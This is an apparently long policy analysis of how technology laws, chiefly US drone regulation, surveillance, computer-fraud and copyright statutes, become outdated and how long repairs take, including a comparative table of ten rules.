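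Early lawsuits over AI chatbots were argued on grounds other than Section 230. In 2025, a Georgia court applied ordinary defamation law and ruled for OpenAI in a case about a false accusation that ChatGPT generated. A mother sued Character.AI over the death of her teenage son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, and the company relied on the First Amendment in asking the court to dismiss the case. Two senators introduced a bill in 2023 to explicitly exclude generative AI from Section 230, but the Senate did not pass it.

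### What it cost to rely on the courts

Courts can fix a statute only when someone brings the right case, and the ruling often covers only that case. *Warshak* came 24 years after the 1986 Act and concerned the contents of e-mail. The same Act let the police obtain other records with a court order that was easier to get than a warrant, and in one robbery investigation they used such an order to get 127 days of location data from a suspect's phone company. In 2018 the Supreme Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* that the police should have had a warrant. The justices limited the decision to location records covering a week or more, and left shorter periods and other kinds of data for later cases.

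In the meantime, the answer depends on where a person sues. A subscriber to the same newsletter may count as a "consumer" in Chicago but not in Detroit. Broadband companies have a similar problem with state law. After the FCC repealed its net neutrality rules in 2017, California passed its own, and an appeals court let them stand in 2022. Companies that had argued for light federal regulation then faced the prospect of different rules in each state.

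A law's text also becomes misleading when courts correct the law but cannot rewrite it. The 1986 Act's text still allows the government to get old e-mail with a subpoena, and a reader has to know the case law to learn that this would probably be unconstitutional.

The end of *Chevron* has made broadband's classification more stable, but it has also made the 1996 categories harder to adapt. When a service fits those categories badly, the FCC can no longer count on judges to accept a new interpretation. If the courts' reading is wrong or out of date, Congress will have to change the law, and it has failed to enact even an e-mail bill that the House passed unanimously.

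## What happened to drone rules?

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which oversees American airspace, chose to regulate drones in stages. It first allowed the flights it considered safest, permitted others case by case, and meant to write broader rules as it gained experience. The agency defends this "crawl-walk-run approach" in *Drone Normalization* (2026) as a way to gather data from small operations without disrupting air traffic. Staged regulation suits a new technology because officials can learn before they commit, but it works only if they move on to the next stage.

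### Hobbyists and camera drones

In the FAA Modernization and Reform Act of 2012, Congress ordered a plan for safely integrating civil drones into American airspace by 30 September 2015. The FAA's web page *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations* still describes full integration as unfinished.

The same act barred the FAA from making "any rule or regulation regarding a model aircraft" if the aircraft met five conditions, which Garland (2018) lists in *Taylor v. Federal Aviation Administration*. The owner had to fly it strictly for recreation, follow the safety guidelines of a nationwide hobby organisation, keep it to 55 pounds (25 kilograms) or less, give way to crewed aircraft, and notify any airport within five miles.

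This exemption suited the hobby as it had existed for decades. Most people who flew model aircraft built them or learned from other club members, and the FAA relied on voluntary standards. In 2013 the Chinese company DJI began selling the Phantom, a ready-to-fly drone that could carry a camera and hold its position by GPS. A buyer could fly one the same day without meeting a club member. The exemption also depended on the purpose of the flight, so the same drone was a model aircraft when its owner filmed a beach for fun and a regulated civil aircraft when he filmed a house for a real estate agent. In January 2015 an off-duty government employee accidentally crashed a Phantom on the White House lawn.

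That December the FAA required owners of drones weighing between 0.55 and 55 pounds, including hobbyists, to register. Registration cost $5, and people who failed to register risked up to three years in prison, according to the Center for Agricultural Law and Taxation's *Federal Court of Appeals Vacates Registration Requirement for Model Aircraft*. About 760,000 hobbyists registered, according to *That Won't Fly*, a note by the law firm Kelley Drye.

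John Taylor, a hobbyist, sued, and in May 2017 a federal appeals court struck down the registration requirement for model aircraft. The FAA had argued that registration served the act's goal of improving safety. Judge Brett Kavanaugh, now on the Supreme Court, answered that Congress could repeal its ban if it wished: "Perhaps Congress should do so. Perhaps not" (quoted in Lawfare).

The FAA could still regulate some hobbyists. As Garland explained when Taylor brought a second case, the registration rule failed because it covered every model aircraft, including those that met all five conditions. Someone who flew a camera drone without following any organisation's guidelines did not meet all five, so the FAA could regulate that person. But an official watching a drone overhead could hardly tell whether its owner followed such guidelines.

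Congress restored registration in December 2017, seven months after the ruling. In October 2018 it repealed the exemption and wrote a narrower one, under which recreational flyers must pass a safety test, register, keep the drone in sight, and get permission to fly in controlled airspace. It also told the FAA to update these limits periodically. Congress acted much faster on drones than it did on old e-mail, probably because *Warshak* gave reformers most of what they wanted, while Taylor's victory left the FAA with a registration rule that covered only some hobbyists and was hard to enforce.

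### Keeping the drone in sight

Businesses that flew drones had to follow the ordinary aviation rules, including one that requires an aircraft to carry its flight manual and certificates on board. A 2012 act let the FAA permit some flights before it had finished a general rule for drones. The agency granted the first of these exemptions to film companies in 2014, and had granted more than 5,000 within two years. Exempted operators generally still needed a licence to fly crewed aircraft, although training for it taught them little about flying a drone.

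The general rule, Part 107, took effect in August 2016. It covers drones under 55 pounds and replaced the crewed-aircraft licence with a remote pilot certificate, which applicants earn by passing a written test. It originally limited flights to daylight or twilight, generally capped altitude at 400 feet, and prohibited flying over bystanders.

Part 107's most important limit is that the pilot, or an observer working with the pilot, must be able to see the drone with no aid except glasses or contact lenses. A live picture from the drone's camera does not count, just as the American car standard did not let a camera and screen replace the mirror. The FAA wants the pilot to know where the drone is and to watch for other aircraft, because the drone must give way to all of them.

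The rule made ordinary commercial flying much easier. Flying's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* (BVLOS means "beyond visual line of sight") reports more than 430,000 registrations under the rule by July 2025. But a company that inspects power lines or delivers parcels gains little from a drone that must stay close to its pilot.

### From safety valve to bottleneck

Part 107 lets the FAA waive several of its limits, including the sight rule, for an operator who shows that a flight would be safe. This kept the rule usable for operators who wanted to do more than it allowed, but the agency struggled with the volume of requests. *Opportunities Exist for FAA To Strengthen Its Review and Oversight Processes* (2018), an audit by the Transportation Department's inspector general, found that the FAA had refused 73 percent of requests to fly beyond sight, over people or in other restricted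 ways, often without explaining why. The auditors warned that slow answers could lead operators to fly without permission.

Five years later, GAO's *Drones* (2023) reported that more than half of 15 industry groups still found the requirements unclear, and that some applicants had received conflicting information from different FAA offices. The trade association AUVSI estimated that the FAA approved 9 percent of waiver requests in 2023 and 19 percent in 2024. Its president gave these figures in *FAA Data Confirms What the Drone Industry Already Knows*, an opinion piece in Inside Unmanned Systems urging the government to replace waivers with a rule. An agency that rejects four requests in five has probably not made clear what it wants, though the low approval rate does not prove that the FAA was too strict, since many applicants may have sent weak safety cases.

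The number of approvals eventually rose. *FAA Makes Significant BVLOS Progress, But Critical Gaps Remain* (McNabb, 2025) describes a later audit that found the FAA had issued 190 beyond-sight waivers to 134 operators by October 2024. GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026) reports more than 1,000 approvals by December 2025. AUVSI counted 203 approvals in 2024 alone, so the counting methods evidently differ, but all the sources show rapid growth. The FAA has also begun using artificial intelligence to process applications.

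Companies that wanted to deliver other people's goods for payment beyond the pilot's sight needed an air carrier certificate, the kind of approval that small airlines hold. A waiver was not enough. The FAA took two and a half years on average to issue each of the first few certificates, and later cut the time to between six and eight months.

The FAA was also supposed to learn from case-by-case permissions how to write the next rule. But in March 2026 GAO found that the agency still did not analyse its waiver reviews for lessons.

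### What became permanent in 2021

The staged approach worked for night flight. Most early waivers were for flying at night, and in 2021 the FAA turned their usual conditions into a general rule. Pilots who have completed updated training or testing can now fly at night without a waiver if the drone has a flashing light visible from three miles away.

The same rule allowed some flights over people. For drones above 0.55 pounds, it mostly requires that a drone that hits someone cause no worse an injury than a rigid object with a set amount of energy would. Manufacturers can meet that limit with a lighter frame, softer materials or a parachute.

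A separate rule, remote identification, requires most drones to broadcast their identity and location. The FAA first proposed that drones also report over the internet, but dropped that requirement after objections. Most pilots had to comply by September 2023, and the agency delayed enforcement until March 2024. A 2025 report commissioned by the FAA raised concerns about how well the systems performed, according to Flying magazine.

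Identification also does little to stop a pilot who ignores the rules. In January 2025 a drone punched a hole in an aircraft fighting wildfires in Los Angeles. FAA administrator Bryan Bedford cited the collision as a reason for new rules on flying drones beyond the pilot's sight. But the pilot had broken existing rules by flying his drone out of sight and in airspace the FAA had closed.

In 2019 DJI released a drone weighing 249 grams, just under the 0.55-pound (250-gram) line, so recreational buyers did not have to register it. A product just under the AI-chip limits undermined the purpose of those rules, but the lighter drone partly served the purpose of the drone rule, because it does less damage when it falls. The weight limit does not help people worried about cameras, since a 249-gram drone can film a garden as well as a heavier one.

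### Who gives way to whom

In June 2021 the FAA convened a committee of companies and aviation groups to advise it on routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight. The committee made 70 recommendations, which formed the basis of the proposed Part 108. Congress and the White House then set a series of deadlines.

| Deadline | Set by | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Congress | Propose a rule | Published 7 August 2025 |
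| July 2025 | President | Propose a rule | Published 7 August 2025 |
| 1 February 2026 | President | Issue the final rule | Missed |
| 7 December 2026 | Congress | Issue the final rule | Still in White House review on 3 December |

The proposal covers drones of up to 1,320 pounds flying below 400 feet. Operators would need a permit, or a certificate for riskier flights, instead of permission for each flight. Responsibility would move from the pilot to the company, which would train its own staff. Nobody would need a pilot certificate. Manufacturers would show that a drone is safe by meeting FAA-approved industry standards.

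The most contested part of the proposal concerns right of way. Many crewed aircraft carry ADS-B, a device that continually broadcasts their GPS position. A crewed aircraft that did not broadcast its position, through ADS-B or an approved alternative, would in many places have to give way to a drone. The exceptions include aircraft using airports, aircraft in the busiest controlled airspace and those over the most densely populated areas (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

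This would reverse the current duty and affect aircraft that often fly low. GAO lists gliders, balloons, crop dusters and some helicopters among those that may legally fly without ADS-B. Drone manufacturers argue that aircraft that don't broadcast their position are too hard to detect, and that crewed aircraft should carry a transmitter. Pilots' groups reply that many old aircraft cannot reasonably carry one, and that newcomers should be responsible for avoiding aircraft already in the airspace.

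The FAA counted roughly 3,100 substantive comments, more than half of them about right of way, according to the trade site DroneXL. In January 2026 the agency reopened comments on that subject until 11 February, ten days after the President's deadline for the final rule. It sent the final version to the White House on 10 July (Harrison 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*).

*Beyond Line of Sight*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies a design flaw in the proposal. Drones would have to detect aircraft that aren't broadcasting their position only in the busiest controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. Population density helps predict how many people a falling drone could hit, but it is a poor guide to whether the drone will meet another aircraft. Crop dusters, for example, work over empty fields, where the proposal would not require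 drones to detect them unless they were broadcasting.

ADS-B may also be a weak basis for a lasting rule. The FAA bars most drones from transmitting on it because large numbers of them could overload the frequencies, so helicopter pilots cannot use it to detect them. The FAA wants industry to develop a two-way system, but GAO found that the agency had set no clear roles or technical milestones. Part 107 relies on human eyesight, and Part 108 could rely on equipment that the FAA already considers inadequate for the long term, although the provision for approved alternatives reduces that risk.

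The proposal would end beyond-sight waivers under Part 107. The training company Pilot Institute warned that this would ground small firms that fly safely by hand and cannot afford highly automated systems. A coalition of operators suggested a simpler route for low-risk manual flights, modelled on how the FAA had permanently allowed night flight.

### Europe's three categories

The European Union adopted a general system earlier. Until 2018, EU law left drones under 150 kilograms to national governments. A new aviation law removed that limit, and the Commission issued common rules in 2019, which applied from the end of 2020. They sort flights by risk into three categories:

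- The open category covers drones under 25 kilograms that stay in sight, below 120 metres and away from crowds. Pilots need no prior permission.
- The specific category covers most other flights, including most of those beyond sight. The operator usually assesses the risks and applies to a national authority.
- The certified category covers the most dangerous flights, such as carrying passengers, and works much like the rules for crewed aircraft.

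In the specific category, most operators use a published method that separately scores the danger to people on the ground and the danger of a mid-air collision. The combined result determines how much evidence the operator must provide. The method avoids the confusion that CSIS found in the American proposal. Because it is in guidance, aviation authorities can improve it without amending the regulation. The international group that wrote it published a revised version in 2024.

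The detailed technical part of the system fared worse. The open category relies on class labels for new drones, each with its own weight limit and design requirements. Standards and certified products arrived late, and the EU postponed the full system by a year, to January 2024. As in the United States, DJI designed drones to fit the weight limits. Its Mavic 3 weighs 895 grams, just under the 900-gram limit for the lightest class that allows a camera drone of that kind.

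European operators have had a standing legal route to fly drones beyond their line of sight for almost six years. Most still have to apply for individual authorisation, just as American operators have to apply for a waiver, and waiting times vary by country. Europe's clearer system has not obviously led to more flying, since Wing and Flytrex built up drone delivery around Dallas under American exemptions.

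### Obsolete or unfinished?

Part 107 still works for the flights the FAA had in mind in 2016. Someone inspecting a roof or photographing a wedding can easily keep the drone in sight, and watching for helicopters is an inexpensive and reliable way to avoid them. CSIS, which wants the rules for longer flights replaced, considers Part 107 appropriate for simple ones.

The FAA expected to relax the line-of-sight rule for longer flights, so it allowed waivers from the start. Salvador and Bennett Moses call a rule obsolete only if it fails because of a change its drafters did not foresee. By that definition, Part 107 is better described as a first stage that lasted too long than as obsolete.

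How much too long the rules lasted depends on when drones could safely fly without a human watching. Test programmes suggest that drones took time to reach that point. McNabb reports that operators in one FAA programme made more than 44,000 flights beyond the pilot's sight, but only about 2 percent of those flights had no separate observer on the ground. Participants blamed immature technology and the lack of traffic-management systems. But these figures may partly reflect the conditions the FAA attached to its approvals, and two participants made 95 percent of the flights, so the figures are weak evidence of what others could have done.

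By July 2024 the FAA was confident enough to let several companies fly drones beyond their operators' sight in the same airspace in North Texas. Counting from the June 2021 committee, repairing the rules has taken five and a half years so far. Dickinson's explanation, that procedure slows agencies down, fits this case better than it fits encryption. The proposal went to the White House in late 2024, came back when the administration changed, and had to go through review again before the public could comment.

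Night flight also needed a new rule, and the FAA finished that one less than five years after Part 107 took effect. It probably went faster because of who had to pay. Putting a flashing light on a drone requires nothing of other pilots, whereas routine flight beyond the operator's sight requires either drone companies to detect aircraft that don't broadcast their position or the owners of those aircraft to buy transmitters.

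## Do technology-neutral rules last longer?

The FAA's main drone rule requires the pilot to keep the drone in sight, which is one way to avoid other aircraft. A technology-neutral rule would require operators to avoid other aircraft by any reliable means. The usual advice to lawmakers favours neutral rules, which advocates expect to last longer, treat competing technologies equally and leave room for new ones.

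*Is There a There There* (2001), an article on internet jurisdiction, argues that standards written for one technology are likely to become outdated as technology changes. By this argument, tests based on core principles should survive those changes.

Geoff Lawn, a legislative drafter in Western Australia, explains equal treatment in *The Loophole* (2014), the journal of the Commonwealth Association of Legislative Counsel. A credit card customer can approve a payment with a signature or a PIN. Both give some assurance that the person paying is the cardholder, so a law that accepts one should accept the other. Lawn calls this functional equivalence. He also wants laws not to hold back new inventions, as Apple complained the common charger rule would.

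### Neutral words and neutral effects

Reed (2007), in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, found that supporters of neutrality use the term in several different senses. A reviewer of Reed's work on the law site Jotwell separates two of them. A rule is indifferent to technology if its wording applies equally well to an activity whatever tools people use. Non-discrimination is the aim that a rule's results should not favour one technology and that the rule should keep working when new ones appear.

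A rule with neutral wording can still favor one technology. The EU's 1999 directive on electronic signatures gave the strongest legal effect to signatures that passed functional tests, but in practice only signatures using public-key cryptography could pass. Equal treatment can also require technology-specific wording. Bennett Moses suggests that lawmakers could reasonably restrict unsolicited faxes more than unsolicited e-mails because the costs differ. A junk fax uses up the recipient's paper, and a neutral ban on "unsolicited messages" would not account for that.

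Koops (2006), in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, treats neutrality as a matter of degree. He thinks legislation should be abstract enough to last, as long as people can still tell what it requires. The right level of abstraction depends on the purpose of the rule, how fast the technology is changing, how urgently people need certainty and how much room courts have to interpret the rule. His suggestions include combining abstract rules with concrete ones and reviewing them periodically.

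Small companies often feel the loss of certainty most. A firm can easily understand a rule that requires a certain component, but if the rule requires a result, the firm may have to guess which equipment would achieve it. *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation* (2015) describes a common compromise, in which regulators set the result and list some technologies that will satisfy it. The list gives firms certainty, and the general wording still allows other solutions.

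### What drafters cannot foresee

Bennett Moses accepts that careful drafting helps. Drafters often use a familiar word as shorthand for a broader idea, such as "document" for any preserved communication, and they can spell out that idea in a definition. But some words become ambiguous in ways nobody could have prevented. A lawmaker in 1800 had no reason to define "mother", because one woman could not yet carry another's genetic child.

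Her best example is radio. When Congress passed the Radio Act of 1927, the only technical way to stop stations from drowning each other out was to put them on different frequencies. Since the 1940s, engineers have developed ways for several transmitters to share a frequency. Keeping stations on separate frequencies therefore matters less than it did, though preventing interference matters as much as ever. Still, a law that only told stations not to interfere would have been little use in 1927, when somebody had to assign the frequencies. Bennett Moses concludes that drafters should write laws around the most general goal that still works in practice. That goal can be very general in competition law, since rules against accumulating market power need not mention any product, but it has to be much more specific for car brakes.

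She therefore thinks neutrality should be a property of the whole legal system, and that no single statute can achieve it. Legislatures can set broad goals and let agencies write the details. Courts can interpret rules in light of their purpose. When a new technology appears, law reform bodies can check which existing rules worked only because it did not exist. She admits that doing this thoroughly could take a professional lifetime.

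Part of this system has weakened since 2007, because the *Chevron* doctrine, which Bennett Moses relied on to let agencies settle statutory ambiguities quickly, has been overruled. She also expected expert agencies to update rules faster than legislatures do, but the encryption limits lasted for years after students cracked encryption of the permitted strength, because officials did not want to change them.

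### Surveillance law

Paul Ohm, a law professor who had worked at the Justice Department, objects to neutral drafting for a different reason. In *The Argument Against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws* (2010), he argues that it is useful for a surveillance law tied to one technology to become obsolete. When police want to use a new tool, they have to go back to Congress, which must weigh privacy against security again with that tool in mind. Under a neutral law, the government's power extends to the new tool without a vote.

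The law on pen registers illustrates the danger. A pen register originally recorded the numbers someone dialled. A 1986 statute lets police get a court order to use one if a government lawyer certifies that the information is relevant to an investigation, and a judge has very little power to refuse. The statute at first covered only devices attached to a telephone line. In 2001 the USA PATRIOT Act replaced that wording with a broad definition that included "signaling information".

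Police were by then using cell-site simulators, devices that imitate a phone mast so that nearby phones reveal their identity and location. Izant (2016) explains that Congress had tried to protect location data in 1994 by barring the authorities from obtaining a phone subscriber's location on pen-register authority alone. But Congress had not foreseen that police would soon be able to collect the data without asking the phone company. In 2005 the Justice Department's surveillance manual relied on the 2001 wording to bring the simulators under the weak pen-register standard, and Congress never voted on whether police should have them.

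Ohm's argument assumes that police may not use a tool until the law allows it. That was not true of the simulators. In 1995 a federal magistrate judge in California concluded that investigators needed no court order to use an early device of this kind, because it was not attached to a telephone line. The narrow statute had left investigators with less supervision than the broad one later did. In 2015 the Justice Department told its agents to get a warrant in most cases. A gap in a specific surveillance law therefore protects people only if some other rule, such as the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches, forbids the surveillance in the meantime.

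### General law and the courts

Dickinson would leave most new technology to general law, which courts can extend case by case, rather than choose between neutral and specific statutes. He calls laws written for one technology "bespoke but brittle", and American lift laws are one of his examples. In 1901 Minnesota required lift operators to hold a licence, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people, and New York later barred women from operating lifts before seven in the morning. Such laws became largely obsolete once passengers could operate lifts themselves.

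Dickinson's argument is stronger for defamation. A Georgia telephone company had to answer for libel after its directory turned a repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", into "Get it in rear". Nobody had composed the insult, but defamation liability depends on whether someone published a false and damaging statement through carelessness or worse. Dickinson argues that the same test works for a chatbot, whose maker is liable if a careless design produced the statement, or if the maker learned that it was false and kept publishing it.

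He concedes that accidents are harder. If a self-driving car swerves to avoid an obstacle that is not there, investigators may be unable to trace the error to any one design choice, and the victim then cannot prove negligence. Courts could leave the loss with the victim and the victim's insurer, make the manufacturer pay without proof of fault, or apply *res ipsa loquitur*, a doctrine that presumes carelessness when that kind of accident normally results from it. The common law allows all three, but they distribute the cost of accidents very differently, and Dickinson's preference for courts gives a judge no basis for choosing among them.

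The history of courts and technology partly supports him. Bennett Moses (2003), in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, points out that courts cannot refuse to decide a case because the law is unclear, so they constantly adapt old rules to new facts. In 1955 an English court had to decide when a contract accepted by telex took effect. A telex was written, like a letter, but instantaneous, like a telephone call, and the court treated it like a telephone call. But Bennett Moses also calls this process slow and piecemeal.

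The railways are the strongest evidence against Dickinson, because in their case the general law became obsolete. In 1842 a Massachusetts court held that a railway worker accepted the ordinary risks of the job and could not sue his employer for an injury that a fellow worker caused. The court reasoned partly that workers were best placed to prevent accidents. Inventors then developed power brakes and automatic couplers, which only the companies could install. The courts' rule spared companies much of the cost of injuries, so they had little incentive to buy the new equipment. According to Bennett Moses, only 16,287 of the 94,787 new freight cars in the United States in 1890 had train brakes, and about a third had automatic couplers.

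Congress required both in 1893, and companies that did not comply could no longer argue in their defence that workers had accepted the risk. The coupler rule covered one specific device, but it described what a coupler must do and named no model. Couplers had to lock on impact, and workers had to be able to release them without stepping between the cars. That requirement is still in force after more than 130 years.

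Lawsuits are also limited because they usually come after someone has suffered harm and cannot make a company test a product before selling it. A company cannot pay more than it owns, so lawsuits do less to deter harms that would cost more than the company is worth. Dickinson's approach is therefore most convincing where accidents are frequent, modest in size and easy to trace.

### "Exceeds authorized access"

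The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 is a test of broad wording because its central offence names no method of breaking into a computer. The Act punishes anyone who obtains information by accessing a computer "without authorization" or in a way that "exceeds authorized access". Someone exceeds authorized access by using permitted access to obtain information that they are "not entitled so to obtain".

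These words applied as easily to smartphones and websites as to the computers of 1986. It was harder to decide what makes a person "entitled" to information. That could depend on a password, or on an employer's policy or a website's terms of use. The question mattered little while few people used computers at work. Once most office workers did, and after Congress had allowed private lawsuits under the Act in the mid-1990s, employers began to sue staff who had taken or misused company files.

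Appeals courts started to disagree in the 2000s. In 2006 a court in Chicago held that an employee who wiped his company laptop before leaving to compete with the firm had lost his authorization by being disloyal. In 2012 courts in California and Virginia refused to treat the misuse of information as unauthorized access. The same behaviour could then be a federal crime in one state and a private dispute in another. Prosecutors also tested the Act's limits. In 2008 a jury convicted a Missouri woman of minor offences for breaking the terms of the social network MySpace with a false profile she had helped create to deceive a thirteen-year-old girl, who killed herself. The judge threw out the verdict the next year because upholding it would have let websites define crimes through their terms of use.

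The Supreme Court took up the question in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had searched a licence-plate database for money. His job gave him access to the database, but department policy allowed him to use it only for police work. The Court held, six to three, that he had not exceeded his authorized access. Under its reading, a person exceeds authorized access by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not by using permitted information for a bad purpose. The majority worried that the government's reading would make criminals of people who embellish a dating profile. The dissenters, as Dickinson explains, thought it wrong to interpret a law from the 1980s in light of how people used computers in 2021.

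The phrase thus remained in force, but appeals courts disagreed about its meaning for about twenty years. In *Van Buren*, the Court resolved part of the dispute but declined to decide whether only technical barriers such as passwords put information off limits, or whether a contract or policy can do so too. Lower courts have therefore had to keep working out when the Act covers automated copying from websites that anyone can visit.

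This episode gives Dickinson's proposal little support. The courts had a short, general phrase to interpret, which is the kind of work he wants them to do, and employees faced an unclear criminal law while they waited for an answer.

### "Now known or later developed"

The Copyright Act of 1976 contains both technology-neutral and technology-specific rules, which makes it a fairer test than most laws. Brad Greenberg used it as his main example in *Rethinking Technology Neutrality* (2016), where he doubted that neutral drafting delivers the benefits its supporters expect. When Congress writes rules for machines that haven't been invented, it cannot weigh what those machines will do, so courts must later do so using words Congress chose for other purposes.

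In 1908 the Supreme Court held that a piano roll, the punched paper that operates a player piano, was not a copy of the music on it, because people could not read it as they read sheet music. That ruling gave Congress good reason to write a technology-neutral definition. The 1976 Copyright Act protects works fixed in any medium "now known or later developed" from which people can perceive them, even if they need a machine to do it. Congress did not have to amend that wording for compact discs, hard drives or memory cards, which makes it one of the most successful neutral definitions in this history.

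But the definition of a copy also covered things that Congress had probably not considered. A computer loads a program into its working memory to run it. In 1993 a federal appeals court held that this made a copy, so a repair company infringed copyright when its technicians switched on customers' computers. Congress passed an exception for repairs in 1998. In 2008 another appeals court held that data passing through a cable company's equipment for about a second did not last long enough to count as a copy. The Act sets no minimum time, so the boundary lies somewhere between the two rulings.

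The Act's definition of a public performance caused more trouble. In 1968 and 1974 the Supreme Court had held that cable systems, which picked up television broadcasts with a large antenna and sent them to subscribers by wire, did not perform the programmes and owed the copyright owners nothing. Congress reversed these rulings in 1976 with another neutral definition, under which anyone who transmits a performance to the public "by means of any device or process" performs it publicly, whether viewers receive it together or in separate places and at different times.

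In 2006 the cable company Cablevision announced a video recorder that kept customers' recordings on its own servers instead of in a box under the television. The system stored a separate copy of a programme for each customer who recorded it, and only that customer could watch that copy. In 2008 the federal appeals court in New York held that playing a recording back was not a public performance, because each transmission could reach only one subscriber. Cablevision could therefore send the same film to a hundred thousand customers without publicly performing it, as long as it stored a separate copy for each.

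A start-up called Aereo built its business on that ruling. From 2012 it streamed broadcast television to subscribers in New York without paying the broadcasters. It kept thousands of tiny antennas in a warehouse, assigned one to each subscriber who was watching, and made a personal copy for each viewer. The same appeals court accepted the scheme, although a dissenting judge called it a "Rube Goldberg-like contrivance". A company can evidently design a product to fit a neutral definition, much as Nvidia designed chips to fall under a numerical limit.

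In June 2014 the Supreme Court ruled six to three against Aereo, relying heavily on the company's resemblance to the cable systems that Congress had meant to cover in the 1976 Copyright Act. The majority said it was not deciding how the law applied to remote recorders or online storage. Justice Scalia objected in dissent that the Court had replaced the Act's words with a test of whether a service looked like cable television, and that nobody could tell how far the test went.

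Congress had dealt with payment through a specific rule. The 1976 Act gave cable systems a licence to carry broadcast programmes for a fee set by formula, without negotiating with every copyright owner. It was unclear whether this licence covered satellite services, which began selling to homes in the 1980s, so Congress created another one in 1988. That licence was temporary, and Congress renewed it several times before making a narrower version permanent in 2019.

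The Supreme Court found Aereo enough like a cable company to need permission under the neutral definition. Aereo then argued that it should also qualify for the cable licence. A trial judge refused in October 2014, following an earlier ruling that internet services were not cable systems under that licence. No licence had been written for internet services, and Aereo filed for bankruptcy the next month. Broadcast television still reached the internet because larger companies negotiated their own agreements with broadcasters.

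### Covering too much and missing cases

The two statutes suggest that neutral and specific rules fail differently. Neutral rules often stay in force but cover too much, as with the repair technicians, or become unclear, as with "authorized access". Specific rules more often cover too little, as when the cable licence did not cover Aereo and the 1992 recorder law did not cover the Rio.

Numerical limits complicate this pattern because they can cover too much as well as too little. A rule that names a device tends to miss whatever replaces it, but a rule that applies to everything above a fixed number covers more products as performance improves. Officials had to keep raising the computer export limits to exclude ordinary machines, and the limits still missed clusters of computers.

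These failures harm different people. When a specific rule misses something, the people it was meant to protect have to persuade the legislature to act, which the record companies never managed to do after the Rio. When a neutral rule is unclear, someone has to risk prosecution or bankruptcy to find out what it means. Cautious companies may never try, and their decisions leave no court record, so studies of litigation probably understate the harm from unclear rules.

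The evidence shows that both kinds of failure happen, but it is weak on how often. The Copyright Act offers the best comparison because the same Congress wrote neutral and specific rules for the same industry, but it is one statute in one country. Court cases also over-represent disputes at the edges of a rule. Judges have spent years on whether a one-second buffer is a copy, but a film on a disc is clearly a copy and needs no ruling. There are clear exceptions on each side. Section 230's neutral wording has needed little reclassification, and the coupler requirement of 1893 has outlived most laws of its time. Ohm, Greenberg and Dickinson all argue from examples they selected, which cannot show which kind of rule lasts longer on average.

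## Which ways of updating a rule worked, and how long did repairs take?

Technology-neutral and technology-specific rules can both become outdated, so the speed of repair matters. Repair time is the number of years between the first clear evidence that a rule is outdated and its amendment, replacement or repeal. The table compares ten rules.

| Rule | Kind | Made | Assumption | First clear failure | Repair | Repair time |
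|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40-bit export limit | Regulation | 1992 | Only governments can break the keys | 1995 | January 2000 | 4½ years |
| MTOPS measure | Regulation, partly fixed by statute | 1992 | A theoretical rating shows how useful a computer is | 1995 | April 2006 | Over 10 years |
| Utah digital signatures | Statute | 1995 | People will buy certificates to sign contracts | 2000 | May 2006 | 6 years |
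| 180-day e-mail rule | Statute | 1986 | People abandon mail they leave on a server | 2004 | None in the text; court ruling in 2010 | 22 years so far |
| Keeping drones in sight (Part 107) | Regulation | 2016 | Only human eyes can keep a drone clear of aircraft | 2021 | Pending | 5½ years so far |
| Copy-limiting system in recorders | Statute | 1992 | People copy digital music on special recorders | 1998 | None | 28 years so far |
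| Hobby-drone exemption | Statute | 2012 | Hobbyists learn from clubs | 2015 | October 2018 | Nearly 4 years |
| Radio band reserved for GSM | EU directive | 1987 | One digital system will be enough | 2007 | 2009 | 2 years |
| Reactor rules written for water cooling | Regulation | From 1956 | Power reactors use ordinary water | Mid-2000s | April 2026 | About 20 years |
| Data-transfer test for AI chips | Regulation | October 2022 | Chips with slower links are much less useful | November 2022 | October 2023 | 1 year |

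The failure dates are judgements. Utah's act arguably failed from the start, but the table uses 2000, when the state adopted a technology-neutral signature law alongside it.

Across all ten rules, time to failure varied more than repair time, ranging from about a month for the chip test to half a century for the reactor rules. Without those two rules, repair time varied more. Six of the ten rules failed within three to six years of being made, and their repair times range from nearly four years to 28 years without a repair. How fast a rule failed also did little to predict how fast it would be fixed. The GSM directive lasted twenty years and took two years to amend, while the recorder law lasted six years and Congress has never fixed it.

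Regulations were not clearly faster to repair than statutes. The five regulations took between one and about twenty years to repair. The five statutes took between two and 28 years, and the 28-year case is still unrepaired. Both rules that have gone more than two decades without a repair are statutes. An obsolete rule that stays in force carries some risk even if nobody uses it. In 1977 an English court convicted the editor of the newspaper *Gay News* of blasphemous libel, more than fifty years after the previous conviction for that offence.

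Much of the delay came before anyone started work on a repair. In December 2000, five years after a study had criticized MTOPS, GAO recommended that the Commerce Department convene experts to look for a better measure, and Commerce disagreed. The experts met in the spring and summer of 2004, nine years after the study, and by the end of that summer they had agreed on the measure that replaced MTOPS.

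### How long American rulemaking takes

Estimates of how long an agency needs to make a rule differ mainly because researchers start counting at different points. Public Citizen, a consumer group that favours stronger regulation, counts from when a rule first appears on the government's published agenda. It looked at economically significant rules, roughly those expected to affect the economy by $100 million a year or more. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) gives Public Citizen's finding as about two and a half years for the average agency and almost four for the Environmental Protection Agency. In *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights*, Public Citizen put the figure for rules finished in 2016 at 3.8 years. A workplace safety rule on silica dust took more than 19 years, according to Safety+Health's *Public Citizen*.

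*What Regulatory Ossification*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, puts the median rulemaking time at 401 days. But that count starts at the initial notice, after the agency has done much of its work, and a median gives little weight to the few rules that take a decade. The same analysis found that 46 percent of rulemakings took less than a year from proposal to final rule, and that the long delays were concentrated in certain agencies. GAO examined 16 rules in detail and found that they took about four years on average, ranging from one year to nearly fourteen.

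The drone rule shows how much the starting point affects the measured length of an update. Cato's method would leave out the four years between the FAA's advisory committee and its proposal, and count only the sixteen months since the proposal.

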